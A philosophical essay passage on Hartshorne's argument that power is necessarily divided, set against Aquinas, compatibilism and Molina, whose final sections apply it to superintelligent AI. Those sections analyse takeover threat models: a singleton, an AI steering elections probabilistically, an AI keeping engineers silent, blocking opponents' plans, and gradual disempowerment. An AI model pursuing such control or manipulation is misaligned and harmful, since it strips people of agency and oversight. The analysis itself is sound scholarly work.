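Hasker is right that the creatures would be missing something. A woman who learned that someone had programmed her friends to like her would feel cheated, even if she had been happy until then. But this does not show that avoiding the deception is worth any amount of suffering.

### A crime God could have stopped

Griffin argued the point with a scene from Dostoevsky in which a soldier uses his pistol to make a baby giggle while its mother watches, then shoots the baby. In Griffin's view, God wanted the soldier to do otherwise and tried to persuade him but could not have controlled him, whereas free-will theism holds that God could have stopped him and did not.

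Basinger offers three possible explanations. God may already intervene as often as human freedom allows. A world in which God prevented more crimes might not be better overall, given everything else that would have to change. Or God may respect each person's humanity so much that he seldom overrides an important decision in that person's life, even if many others suffer for it. The third explanation is the hardest to accept in this case, since the soldier's decision ended the baby's life.

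Hasker argued that if God routinely prevented wrongdoing, people would have much less reason to form communities that restrain it. Griffin replied that critics are asking God to prevent only the worst crimes. The usual answer is that other crimes would then be the worst, and people would make the same complaint about those. But parents can let children take risks without leaving them in mortal danger, and Griffin thought that a perfectly wise God could find a similar balance. He was right that the difficulty of drawing an exact line doesn't justify letting every crime happen.

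Clayton thinks God never intervenes to prevent innocent suffering. In *The Predicament of Belief* (2011), he and Steven Knapp proposed the "not-even-once" principle, according to which a good God who prevented innocent suffering once would have to do so every time. Edwards illustrates it with a plane crash that kills 99 of the 100 people on board. If God worked a miracle to save the survivor, God was terribly unfair to the others. Edwards also thinks that if God saved everyone from every danger, nobody would develop any sense of responsibility.

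But letting the hundredth passenger die would be a strange way to make the crash fairer. A doctor with unlimited medicine who treats one patient out of a hundred has wronged the other 99, but she would not correct that by treating nobody. Clayton and Knapp have a better argument, that rational agents can develop only in a regular world. This counts against frequent miracles, but it is hard to see how a single misfire of the soldier's pistol would have made the world too irregular to learn from.

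Basinger admits that the free-will theist's explanations are defensive, while the process explanation follows naturally from the rest of process theism. He prefers free-will theism anyway, because he finds the process account of reality less plausible. That is a reasonable way to decide, since the process explanation works only if that account is true.

The process explanation is also less complete than it looks. Hasker points out that even on Griffin's view, God encouraged the world to develop creatures capable of such crimes, when he could have left it at a simpler stage. Griffin agreed that God was responsible in that sense but denied that God was to blame, because creatures who can enjoy as much as we do must also have enough freedom to be dangerous.

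Griffin also inferred that if all creatures necessarily have some power, God cannot determine any state of affairs alone. The inference fails if God could jam the pistol, because the soldier would still have made his own decision. To explain why God did not save the baby, a process theist must therefore say something about how God acts, not only that power is necessarily divided.

### Oord's thousand qualifications

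*The Death of Omnipotence and Birth of Amipotence* (2023), by the Nazarene theologian Thomas Jay Oord, makes perhaps the boldest recent case that power is necessarily divided. "Amipotence" is his word for the power of love. He argues that theologians have qualified omnipotence so often that the word no longer means anything. These qualifications include that God cannot make a square circle, change the past, do wrong, control free creatures, or do things that require a body. Oord also holds that God "everlastingly and necessarily creates", never out of nothing, and never brings about a result alone.

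Clark (2023), in *Omnipotence's Pseudocide by a Single Qualification*, replies that Oord's long list reduces to the claim that God cannot do what is logically impossible, which almost every theologian has said. Even the claim that God cannot control free creatures falls under this one, because it is contradictory for one being to cause another's libertarian free choice.

Clark is right that the length of the list proves nothing. The rule against dividing by zero has infinitely many applications, and they don't undermine arithmetic. But he passes quickly over the more important disagreement, which is whether God can choose between controlling an event and letting it be random. Clark says God can. Oord denies this because he thinks that to exist is to exert power, a premise Clark leaves readers to judge. If the premise is necessarily true, a creature under God's complete control is as impossible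 as a square circle, and Clark should add it to the single item on his own list. If it is false, God could have made such a creature, and creatures have power only because God chose to give it to them.

Clark also complains that Oord often attacks the view that God determines everything and then claims to have refuted omnipotence. Like Pike's objection, this one is fair because a God who could determine everything may still leave a great deal to others.

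### Which shares can be taken back

Calling power a gift does not settle whether the giver could have withheld it. Oord's God creates necessarily, and the Sun gives the Earth light but could not do otherwise. Even if God gave something freely, it does not follow that God can take it back. Someone who chooses to tell a friend a secret cannot make the friend forget it. Clayton similarly says that God's decisions about the laws of nature now constrain God, although he concedes that God could still suspend them. A share of power is secure only if God *cannot* withdraw it, since a share that God merely has good reasons not to withdraw lasts only as long as those reasons do.

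The University of Idaho page goes further and argues that even the possibility of God using a veto treats people as means to God's ends. That is too strong, because a lifeguard does not use swimmers merely by being able to drag them out of the water. But a veto can matter even if nobody uses it. An employee whose manager could sack her at any time may make the same decisions as a colleague with a permanent contract, but she depends on her manager's good mood. If God can revoke people's freedom, they similarly depend on God continuing to want them to have it.

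Process theists hold that every individual must have *some* power, but not that anyone must have as much as a human being, so their view offers people less security than it seems to. Hasker observes that if human freedom had turned out to be too harmful, the God of process theism could have let the world revert to an earlier stage with no human beings, in which atoms would still have had their slight power to determine themselves.

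People lose their freedom in much the same way without God's intervention. An anaesthetist can take away a patient's power to decide anything for several hours, while on Hartshorne's theory every molecule in the patient's body goes on making its own small decisions.

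## Whether choices can be free and still be fixed by another

An anaesthetist stops a patient from choosing at all, but a subtler power would leave him free to choose and still determine what he chose. Hartshorne's example, in which two agents produce a joint result that nobody decided on, excludes this power because he stipulated that the agents decide independently. But theologians have described two ways God might have it. God might cause people to make particular choices freely, or might know what each person would freely choose in every situation and bring about a situation in which that person would choose what God wants.

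### Causing a free act

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas raised the objection that nothing moved by something else is free and that God moves people, since the Bible says that God turns the king's heart wherever he wishes. Aquinas replied that a free agent must be a cause of its own action but need not be the first cause. God moves each thing according to its nature, so a person God moves still chooses. Aquinas thought that a sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it should run, whereas a person compares courses of action and could judge either way. God's causing the person's judgment does not make it instinctive.

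In *Whether the will of God imposes necessity on the things willed?*, another article of the same work, Aquinas asked how something can be contingent, meaning it could have failed to happen, if nothing can hinder God's will. Some people answered that God works through causes that can fail, as sunlight fails to help a defective plant. Aquinas rejected this because no defect in a creature can stop God from getting what he wills. He answered that God's will is so effective that it settles how a thing happens as well as what happens. On this view, if God wills that Anna freely order tea, she will freely order it.

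Aquinas added that "if God wills it, it happens" is a necessary truth, but this does not make the event itself necessary. He was right about the logic. Let W stand for "God wills that Anna orders tea", T for "Anna orders tea" and □ for "necessarily". Then □(W → T) does not imply □T, because W might have been false.

That keeps T from being necessary, but it doesn't mean T is up to Anna. She has no say over whether W is true or whether T follows from W, so it seems she has no say over T. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the consequence argument, usually with the distant past and the laws of nature in place of God's will. A defender of Aquinas has to find a fault in it.

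Hartshorne called Aquinas's position double-talk and compared it to gangsters who tell someone exactly what to do and add, "You are going to like it". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because gangsters have to overcome their victim's will, while Aquinas's God gives people their wills. But Hartshorne's objection does not depend on a threat. If God settled from eternity that Anna would order tea, down to the movement of her hand, she has nothing left to decide. Hartshorne found it bizarre that a supremely free God would use that freedom to make creatures without freedom.

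Followers of Aquinas can answer as they did about Ruth's love for God. God gives Anna her existence, her power to choose and her use of that power, so the act comes wholly from God and wholly from Anna, at different levels. A novel is a partial analogy. Jane Austen decided that Elizabeth Bennet would refuse Mr Collins, but Elizabeth also refuses him for her own reasons, and nobody in the story makes her do it. The refusal can't be divided into Austen's share and Elizabeth's.

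Comparing God to an author explains how God can cause a choice without coercing the person who makes it, but the comparison also helps Hartshorne. Elizabeth could not have accepted Mr Collins unless Austen had written a different book, so Elizabeth never settled anything. Followers of Aquinas can point out that Anna is real and Elizabeth is not, but they would still have to explain why that matters if God determines everything Anna does.

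Oomen contrasts Aquinas, who thought that God could produce by himself anything that creatures normally produce, with Whitehead, who thought that no cause could completely determine what another thing does. Anna's choice is an awkward case for Aquinas's general claim, because a choice that God made without her would not be hers. Aquinas could reply that "Anna's choice, made without Anna" is a contradiction, like a man who is a donkey. God would then need Anna to make the choice, but he would not need her permission.

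If God and Anna work at different levels, Hartshorne cannot object that they must divide the credit for her act. But this does not answer the consequence argument unless an act can be up to Anna even though something else guarantees it, as compatibilists say it can.

### The compatibilist answer

According to compatibilists, Anna has a say over her order because she would have ordered coffee if she had wanted it. That can be true even if she has no say over the remote causes of her wanting tea, so on this view the consequence argument fails at its last step. One being could then settle every choice in the world by arranging the causes of what people want, and everyone would still be free. Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas held this kind of compatibilism about God's causation.

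Hartshorne attacked the idea that people are free when their own character determines what they do. He traced the adult's character back to the child's character and surroundings, the child's to the infant's, and so on to the fertilised egg, and he could find no freedom anywhere in the series. A compatibilist can answer that freedom develops gradually. A fertilised egg cannot speak French, but it may become a woman who speaks it fluently, and she really has that ability even though she did not choose to grow up in Lyon. The series is a problem only for someone who already thinks that a free choice cannot have a complete set of causes.

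He also argued that motives and laws are too general to fix a particular act. A wish to be helpful does not determine which hand Anna holds the door with, and a principle of kindness rules out unkind acts without determining which kind act she does. This is true of motives as people normally describe them. But determinists hold that the laws fix what happens only in combination with the exact state of the world, and general laws do yield particular results when combined with particular facts. For example, the law of falling bodies is general, but it implies that a ball falling from rest 20 metres up, with no air resistance, will land after √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 2.02 seconds.

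Hartshorne also complained that nobody could use determinism to make a decision, the same complaint he had made about Lincoln's belief. This does not show that either view is false.

These objections do little damage to compatibilism about blind causes. Compatibilism is harder to defend when someone determines a choice on purpose. Suppose a rich man wants a particular girl to marry his son. For twenty years he secretly selects her schools, friends and books, and he understands minds well enough to be certain of the result. She falls in love with the son, thinks it over carefully and marries him. Her decision meets the compatibilist's conditions for freedom, but many people would hesitate to call it hers. Hartshorne was thinking of something similar when he wrote of puppets whose master lets them think they make decisions.

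A compatibilist can say that the girl chose freely and that the rich man wronged her anyway. Another possible reply is to add the condition that a choice is free only if nobody else planned its causes. Hartshorne's conclusion would then stand even if determinism were true, because no one could fix a free choice on purpose. But the condition has the strange consequence that the girl would have been free if accident had given her the same schools, friends and books, even though nothing in her mind would have been different.

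Without the extra condition, Hartshorne has no argument against one being who fixes the complete outcome of a world of free people. He can still say that nobody could do this to people with libertarian freedom, but a compatibilist may doubt that such people exist. The rich man succeeded because he controlled or foresaw everything that mattered to the girl's decision. A weaker planner, who controls a few of the causes and cannot foresee the rest, cannot guarantee a choice even if determinism is true. A planner who fixed every choice would need something like God's knowledge and power, and would share responsibility for every murder.

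### Alston's middle way

Alston, a former student of Hartshorne's, accepted much of his criticism of Aquinas but saw no reason to give up omnipotence. Hartshorne had claimed that the central doctrines of classical theism belong together, so that it is a mistake to accept some and reject others. Alston listed ten points on which Aquinas and Hartshorne disagreed, and thought Hartshorne was right on four. He agreed that Aquinas was wrong to say that creatures make no difference to God, that God has no unrealised potential, that everything true of God is necessarily true, and that God is wholly simple. But he saw no reason to give up creation out of nothing or God's timelessness either.

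One of Hartshorne's arguments that persuaded Alston used the example of a woman listening to a bird. She could have been asleep, so God could have been in a different state, which Aquinas denied. But it does not follow that there is anything God cannot do. Alston thought Hartshorne's separate argument, that every being has some power, proved at most that God does not have all the power there is. He said classical theists use "omnipotence" to mean the power to do anything God wills, and God may will that creatures have power too.

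Hartshorne's argument does not apply to this definition, much as it did not apply to Pike's standard view. But the definition as it stands is too easy to satisfy. Pike's Gid, who makes only leather sandals, can do everything he wills if sandals are all he wills to make. Hartshorne touched on this in a response printed with Alston's essay. He agreed that God can do whatever God wills, and asked what God does will. He and Alston both thought that God wills creatures to be free, and Hartshorne added that God had no alternative.

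Alston's defence relies on God's delegating free choices, so it does not explain how God could fix them. Alston's omnipotent God could settle what Anna will drink or leave the choice to her, but could not do both if she has libertarian freedom. Aquinas's followers and the compatibilists hold that a choice can be settled by another and still be free. Alston conceded that Aquinas's own account of delegation is open to criticism, and he allowed for a God who responds to choices without having determined them.

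### Choosing the circumstances

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, proposed that God could plan what people freely do without causing their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that God knew, before creating anything, what every possible free creature would do in any circumstances. God could use these facts, which God did not decide, when choosing whom to create and where to put them. This knowledge is called middle knowledge because it falls between God's knowledge of everything that could happen and God's knowledge of what will.

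The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Jessica, who might be offered a grant. Suppose that there are three ways to offer it to her, and that these are the facts about what she would do:

| How the offer reaches Jessica | What she would freely do |
|---|---|
| a letter comes in a busy week | refuse |
| her old teacher telephones | accept |
| the director takes her to lunch | refuse |

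Someone who knew these facts and wanted Jessica to accept the offer would arrange the telephone call. Jessica would think about the offer and accept it. Nothing would determine her answer, so she would have libertarian freedom. The person arranging the call would have picked a row of the table without forcing, tricking or threatening her. Philosophers call this *weakly actualising* her acceptance, which means bringing about a situation in which she would freely accept, without causing her to accept.

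The plan also depends on the teacher making the call, and the teacher may be free too. The chooser therefore has to know what circumstances would lead the teacher to make the call freely, and what circumstances would lead other people to bring those about freely. Molina's God knows all of this and could plan a whole history of free choices.

Molina is a harder opponent for Hartshorne than Aquinas because Molina grants that people have libertarian freedom. In Hartshorne's example, X does A, Y does B, and no one decides on the combination AB. But a God with middle knowledge could intend AB all along and put X where X would freely do A and Y where Y would freely do B. God would not, strictly, have *determined* AB, since X and Y could have done otherwise. Still, a being who can choose a complete outcome in advance and be certain of getting it has most of what anyone could want from total control.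 To exclude such a being, Hartshorne needs an open future as well as libertarian freedom.

### If she would always refuse

The chooser picks the row but doesn't control what is in it. If Jessica would refuse in all three circumstances, nobody can arrange for her to accept freely. An omnipotent being could move her hand across the form, or perhaps make her want the grant, but in neither case would she accept freely in the libertarian sense.

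Plantinga made this limit well known. Jessica could freely accept without contradiction, so there is a possible world in which she does. But God could not create that world, because she would refuse if God set up any of the three situations. Plantinga gave the name "Leibniz's Lapse" to the mistaken belief that an omnipotent God could have created any possible world. He used the same limit in his reply to the problem of evil, arguing that God may have been unable to create free human beings who never did wrong, because of what they would freely do.

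With three circumstances and two possible responses to each, there are 2³ = 8 possible tables. A chooser who wants an acceptance can get it in seven of the tables, and a chooser who wants a refusal can also get it in seven. In six, both are available. With 20 circumstances there are 1,048,576 possible tables, and she refuses every time in only one. But the tables need not be equally likely, so this count doesn't show that the limit is negligible for a God with countless circumstances to choose from. Someone who despises the foundation may turn down its money whatever the circumstances.

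Flint and Freddoso include this limit in their definition of omnipotence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not require an omnipotent being to control the facts about what others would freely do, or to bring about choices that those facts rule out. Molina's God therefore has to work with facts he did not determine, however skillfully he uses them.

### Only a range of possibilities

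Hartshorne never discussed Molina's theory directly, but his view of the future leaves nothing to put in the table. He found a forerunner in Lequier, who said to God, "Thou hast created me creator of myself". If Jessica partly creates herself by deciding, then before she decides there is no fact about what she will do, only a range of things she may do.

In 1939 Hartshorne put this by saying that statements about undecided acts are neither true nor false. He became unhappy with that, because it meant giving up a basic law of logic, and he worked out an alternative. At any time before Jessica responds to an offer, exactly one of these statements is true:

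| Statement | It is true if past conditions |
|---|---|
| Jessica will accept | require her to accept |
| Jessica will not accept | prevent her from accepting |
| Jessica may or may not accept | permit either |

While Jessica's choice is open, the third statement is true and the other two are false. This breaks no law of logic. In a country where voting is optional, for example, "the law requires people to vote" and "the law requires people not to vote" are both false. An all-knowing God would know that Jessica may do either, and would be mistaken to believe anything more definite.

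On this account, every row of Jessica's table should read "may accept or refuse". Someone choosing her circumstances could know at most how likely each response is. If she has an 80 per cent chance of accepting when her teacher telephones, arranging the call makes sense, but one such plan in five will fail. Choosing her circumstances influences what she does without determining it.

A plan that requires a particular response from every person becomes less likely to succeed as more people are involved. Suppose 20 people each have an 80 per cent chance of accepting a grant, independently of one another. The probability that all of them accept is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, but the probability that more than half accept is about 99.7 per cent. Someone who wants only a majority can therefore be almost as confident as Molina's God.

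Other critics of Molina ask what could make the entries in the table true. "If you had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because of what causes glass to break. But if the offer caused Jessica's acceptance, or logically guaranteed it, she would not have libertarian freedom. If it did neither, nothing seems to connect the offer to her acceptance. A believer in middle knowledge can reply that some truths of this sort need no such connection. For example, "If you had asked, I would have helped" seems like something that could be true. Hartshorne could treat this remark as a report on the speaker's character so far, which makes it likely, but not certain, that she would have helped.

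Hartshorne also denied that there are possible people who do not exist. In his view, there were no facts about Jessica before creation, only the possibility of people of various kinds. This is a reason to doubt that God could use middle knowledge to decide whom to create, but not a reason to doubt that someone could use it on a person who is already alive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a hint of irony in claiming to know what Hartshorne would have said to Molina, but that claim can rest on his published views rather than on middle knowledge.

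### Predictions that come true

The main reply to Hartshorne is that people often make true predictions about free choices. On Friday, Jessica's brother says, "She will accept," and on Saturday she does. Nearly everyone would say that he was right, but on Hartshorne's account he said something false, because on Friday she could still have refused. Hartshorne admitted that this sounds paradoxical, but he pointed out that a false scientific law can also pass a test. In his view, her acceptance does not show that the prediction was true, although a refusal would have shown that it was false.

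The comparison is not very convincing. A false law can pass a test because it also covers other cases, some of which it gets wrong. The brother predicted only one event, and it happened. To call his prediction false, Hartshorne has to take "will" to mean "must". People sometimes use the word that way. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge asks whether he is seeing things that will be or only things that may be, and he hopes to hear that they can still be changed. But someone who bet that Jessica would accept would expect to be paid when she did, even if she might have refused.

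Even if the brother was right, Molina needs more than true predictions. Jessica's acceptance on Saturday explains why the prediction was true, but nobody sent the letter, so no response to it could explain why "refuse" was the correct entry for that row. Knowing what will actually happen also would not help anyone choose. If God knows that the teacher will telephone and that Jessica will accept, it is too late to use that knowledge to decide whether the teacher should telephone. So someone can think Hartshorne was wrong about "will" and still reject middle knowledge.

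Many classical theists would object to the words "too late" because they think God is outside time. Boethius, a sixth-century Roman philosopher, compared God to the centre of a circle, which is equally distant from every point on the circumference. Alston compared God to a person watching a bee, who may take in a twentieth of a second of its flight in a single act of perception. God might take in the whole of time in the same way. Hartshorne, agreeing with Lequier, replied that what is timelessly true cannot be untrue at any time. If God timelessly sees Jessica accept on Saturday, her choice is not open on Friday.

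Alston did not think that a contingent fact had to be open. His example was that he had gone to bed at 10.15 the night before, which was contingent although nobody could change it any more. Hartshorne answered that yesterday was once tomorrow, so the bedtime was contingent because it had once been open. This explains the example, but it does not prove that a fact must be open, or have once been open, to be contingent.

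The disagreement matters more for God's knowledge than for God's power. Someone who sees a bee turn left has not made it turn left. Likewise, a God who timelessly saw every free choice would not control those choices by seeing them. To plan them, God would still need either the power that Aquinas described or the knowledge that Molina described.

If Molina was right, little of Hartshorne's conclusion holds. God still needs Jessica's own decision to get a free acceptance, and cannot get one if she would always refuse. But wherever the facts about what people would freely do are favourable, God can select everything that they do. This makes God more responsible for what they do. Hartshorne's God could have known only how likely Dostoevsky's soldier was to shoot the baby, whereas Molina's God would have known that the soldier would do it if he met the mother and child, and could have sent him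 down another road.

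## What the argument implies for a superintelligent AI

Some people fear that a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in practically every intellectual task, would decide everything that happened to us. Hartshorne argued that no being could do that, and a superintelligence raises his question even if it is not a God in Anselm's sense. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, comes close to making this connection when he tests an argument about friendly AI by applying it to God, but he means the all-powerful God described by the philosopher Richard Swinburne, not Hartshorne's. Slater (2025), in *A Charter for AI & Humanity in Processually Becoming, Part 1*, a blog post written with ChatGPT, draws on Whitehead to discuss consciousness and restraint in AI. Applying Hartshorne's own argument to AI therefore means working out what follows from his premises.

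### Which premises carry over

Hartshorne began with the greatest power that anyone can coherently conceive. That premise does not apply to a superintelligence, which only has to be much more capable than we are.

When applied to an AI, the argument hardly needs Hartshorne's premise that whatever is actual has some power of its own. Theologians could answer that premise by saying that God lends creatures their power, or that God causes their choices at a different level. Neither answer is available for an AI, which did not create people, does not keep them in existence and acts in the world as one cause among others. If even one person determines one thing, the AI does not have all the power, whether or not cells and atoms have any power of their own.

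Even if determinism were true, an AI would not hold all the power. No one would then be an agent in Hartshorne's sense, but people's choices would still have many causes that the AI never arranged, including their genes and childhoods. The AI might not be an agent in his sense even without determinism, since its code and inputs may already settle everything it does. That makes little difference to the people it affects, because it could still limit their options, as a flood does when it closes every road out of a village.

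Process theists' reasons for thinking that God does not overrule people apply much less well to an AI. They said that a God without a body at any particular place could not carry a child to bed, but an AI could run machines that pick the child up, lock doors or freeze bank accounts. It would know far less than Hartshorne's God and have no influence over the laws of nature, but it might have a kind of control that his God lacks. It also would not need to have given people their power in order to take it away.

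Since an AI clearly could not determine every complete outcome, what matters is which features of human life it could fix.

### A single agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes one form such control might take. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom wrote that a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else were powerful enough to thwart its plans, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced.

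Hartshorne's argument does not exclude a singleton, because Bostrom defined a singleton by its control over major features of its domain. It could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could merely enforce certain background conditions. In this respect it would resemble Hartshorne's God, who sets the laws of nature and leaves the details to creatures.

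The ability to prevent threats is the more worrying of the two powers. A singleton can guarantee that it stays in charge, so everyone else acting together cannot guarantee its removal, even if eight billion people go on making free decisions.

Bostrom thought that life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that the singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control kept challengers from emerging. He also thought a singleton could have advantages, such as preventing arms races, which independent states may be unable to stop. But if it went bad, there would be no other society to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

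### Closing options and replying to choices

The simplest way for an AI to fix one feature of what happens is to remove some of people's options. Suppose an AI runs a country's railways and never sells a ticket to the border. Passengers still decide whether to travel and where else to go, but nobody leaves the country by train. Hartshorne's argument would rule this out only if the AI left everyone with a single option in everything they did, because then there would be no agents. His God limits people by general laws, whereas an AI could treat individuals differently, for example by refusing one passenger a ticket and selling it to the next.

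An AI that watched what people did and reacted faster than they could would also have the advantage of moving second, like the player who wanted an even total. Hartshorne's argument doesn't rule out an AI using this advantage to control a feature of the outcome, as long as that feature doesn't consist of other people's free choices. The AI could not, for example, use it to ensure that twenty people would freely thank it.

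An agent that moves second can also close options much more precisely. To rule out two scarves in advance, a law had to forbid either Xavier or Yvonne to buy a scarf at all. A shop could instead wait until Xavier had bought his present, and refuse to sell Yvonne a scarf only if he had bought one. If he had bought a book, she could still buy either present. This prevents the bad outcome and leaves the other three possible.

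The gain from waiting is much larger with twenty people. Closing one person's option in advance excluded half of all the outcomes to prevent a single catastrophe. If the people choose in turn, someone can wait until nineteen have chosen, close the last person's option only if it would cause the catastrophe, and so exclude no other outcome.

A benevolent AI could prevent some disasters while barely restricting people's freedom, which general laws cannot do. But a malicious one could let people organise against it however they liked and block only the last step of any plan about to succeed. In both cases the AI would need to see what people were doing, and it would lose much of its advantage if they all acted at once.

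### Steering one person and steering a thousand

An AI might instead choose the circumstances in which people decide, as Molina's God does. But it would lack God's middle knowledge of what each person would freely choose in any circumstances. It would have to predict choices from past behavior, and could know at most how likely each one was. If people have libertarian freedom and the future is open, Hartshorne's argument implies that the AI could not guarantee any particular choice. How much this protects people depends on how many of their choices the AI's plan relies on.

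Suppose 100 engineers know something that an AI needs to keep secret. By approaching each engineer at the right time and in the right way, the AI has a 95 per cent chance of getting that engineer to keep quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of keeping the secret, the AI would need a chance of about 99.3 per cent with each engineer.

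People's freedom limits what a superintelligent AI can control. A plan that fails if anyone refuses is a bad plan in a world with many free people, however persuasive the planner is. The same limit applies to a benevolent AI that hopes nobody will ever commit murder but is unwilling to take away anyone's options.

But many plans do not need everyone to comply. The chance that at least 90 of the 100 engineers do as the AI wants is about 99 per cent. An election needs only a majority. If 1,000 people vote independently and each has a probability of 0.6 of voting as the AI wants, the expected number of such votes is 600. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that number, is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5. The AI would lose the majority only if the total fell short by 100 votes, or about 6.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly one in ten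 billion.

| Chance that each voter goes the steered way | Chance of a majority among 1,000 voters |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 48.7 per cent |
| 52 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 60 per cent | about 99.99999999 per cent |

In the last row, each voter still has a 40 per cent chance of voting the other way. Nobody could be at all confident how any one of them would vote, but the result of the election is nearly settled. A larger electorate needs even less steering. With a million independent voters, the majority would be just as secure if each had about a 50.3 per cent chance of voting the intended way.

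Strictly speaking, the AI has not determined the result, because all 1,000 people could vote against it. Hartshorne's argument rules out certainty, but a one in ten billion chance of failure is negligible for someone trying to win an election.

These figures depend heavily on voters deciding independently, but real voters talk to one another, read the same news and may ask the same AI for advice. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the steering stays hidden and each voter votes the steered way with probability 0.65. There is a 20 per cent chance that a newspaper exposes it and the probability falls to 0.4 for every voter. Averaged over both cases, each voter's probability is still 0.6. But the steered side almost certainly loses if the story comes out, so its chance of failure is now about one in five.

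Weak correlations can matter too. If the correlation between every pair of voters is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 15.5 to about 51 votes, and failure is less than two standard deviations away.

Correlation, however, makes the secret easier to keep. If all 100 engineers follow a colleague they admire, the AI has to persuade only that colleague, and the probability that everyone keeps quiet rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. People who act together are easier to control completely if the AI can move the whole group, but they are also more likely to upset a plan that relies on their average behaviour. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton used to illustrate self-fulfilling prophecies. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money and it does fail,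 which someone who had studied the customers one at a time would not have expected.

### Changing what people want

An AI could also try to change people's desires by influencing for years which stories they heard, which teachers they had and who kept them company. New desires would change which acts were open to a person, or make some more likely than others. But these desires could not guarantee a particular act that was also free in the libertarian sense, because if they left only one act open, the person would have nothing left to decide.

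Hartshorne's argument rules out an AI that guarantees what people freely choose by shaping their desires, but not one that makes nearly everyone want to keep it in charge. For compatibilists, it does not rule out even the first kind of AI, because in the example of the rich man who raised a girl to marry his son, the girl met their conditions for choosing freely.

Hartshorne's social view offers little reassurance about an AI that governs by persuasion, because persuasion is the power that his God has over every creature. An AI that advised everyone through their phones would have a crude version of the same power. Hartshorne trusted God with it because he believed God is perfectly good and is affected by everything that creatures feel. If the persuader lacks those two qualities, the absence of force protects people less than process theists sometimes suggest. Experiments are needed to establish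 how much AI systems can influence people in this way.

### Removing the agents

Hartshorne's conclusion applies only while there are other agents. It would no longer apply if an AI killed everyone or kept everyone unconscious. *Singleton*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy one when it came to power.

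Each death would increase the AI's share of the power without giving it any new ability, which is another reason not to measure power by share.

Hartshorne would deny that a superintelligent AI could hold all the power, because in his view atoms would still be deciding things. But he did not think any particular creature was necessary, so his argument gives no reason to expect that humans will always be among the agents who share power.

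### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also stay alive and keep all their options while their choices affect less and less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason becomes weaker as AI systems take over more of the work and the thinking. Elections might continue even though most important decisions no longer depended on how people voted.

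Hartshorne's argument offers no protection here, because it concerns what one being could control, and no single being needs to control much for people to lose their influence. Each company might replace some staff because its competitors had done so, and each ministry might rely on AI advice because it was quicker. Nobody would have decided that people should lose their influence. If earlier conditions had not guaranteed the loss either, it would be chance in Hartshorne's sense, like the two scarves.

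The researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but says owners of capital would still receive income from it and could have AI systems invest it for them. Governments could tax any money AIs earned, and human buyers could keep rejecting books, films and ideas that were bad for them. Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

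He concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI, which does not reliably pursue what people want from it, or end with a small number of people holding power. He thinks everyone could lose power even if researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

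Davidson is probably right that the people at the top would lose control last, but that is little comfort to everyone else. Someone who has no capital and holds no office would be much like the minority shareholders, who voted freely but could not save the warehouse.

A ruler can also keep formal power after losing real power. British tax officials work in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends the money. But kings noticed they were losing that power. Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was beheaded, which suggests that rulers who could see what was happening would resist.

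Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the loss of human influence, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and change where it leads. The expectation of very powerful AI might therefore cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

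This is the best case for treating the division of power as a limit on what AI could do to human society. People who decide things for themselves may refuse, and they may refuse together, which is how the steered election failed. But they also need leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink. Movements can also make things worse, as bank runs do. Jedlička shows that the slide is not inevitable, but not that people would stop it in time.

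Davidson also objects to counting every decision that passes to an AI as a loss. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let a well-aligned AI make decisions that it would make better than people do. A patient who defers to a good surgeon makes fewer decisions and gets more of what she wants. But she can usually ask for another surgeon, while people might have no way to replace a superintelligence once they depended on it.

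### Free choices under a master

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) centers on the lack of any way to replace a superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster however kindly they treated us, relying on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Her interference is arbitrary if nothing forces her to take account of what the other wants. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is not free in Pettit's sense, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

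Domination in this sense depends on what someone could do, so it is compatible with Hartshorne's conclusion. An AI that never interfered with anyone and let people decide everything in their lives would still dominate them if it could step in whenever it chose. Their power would be as insecure as a share of power that God could take back.

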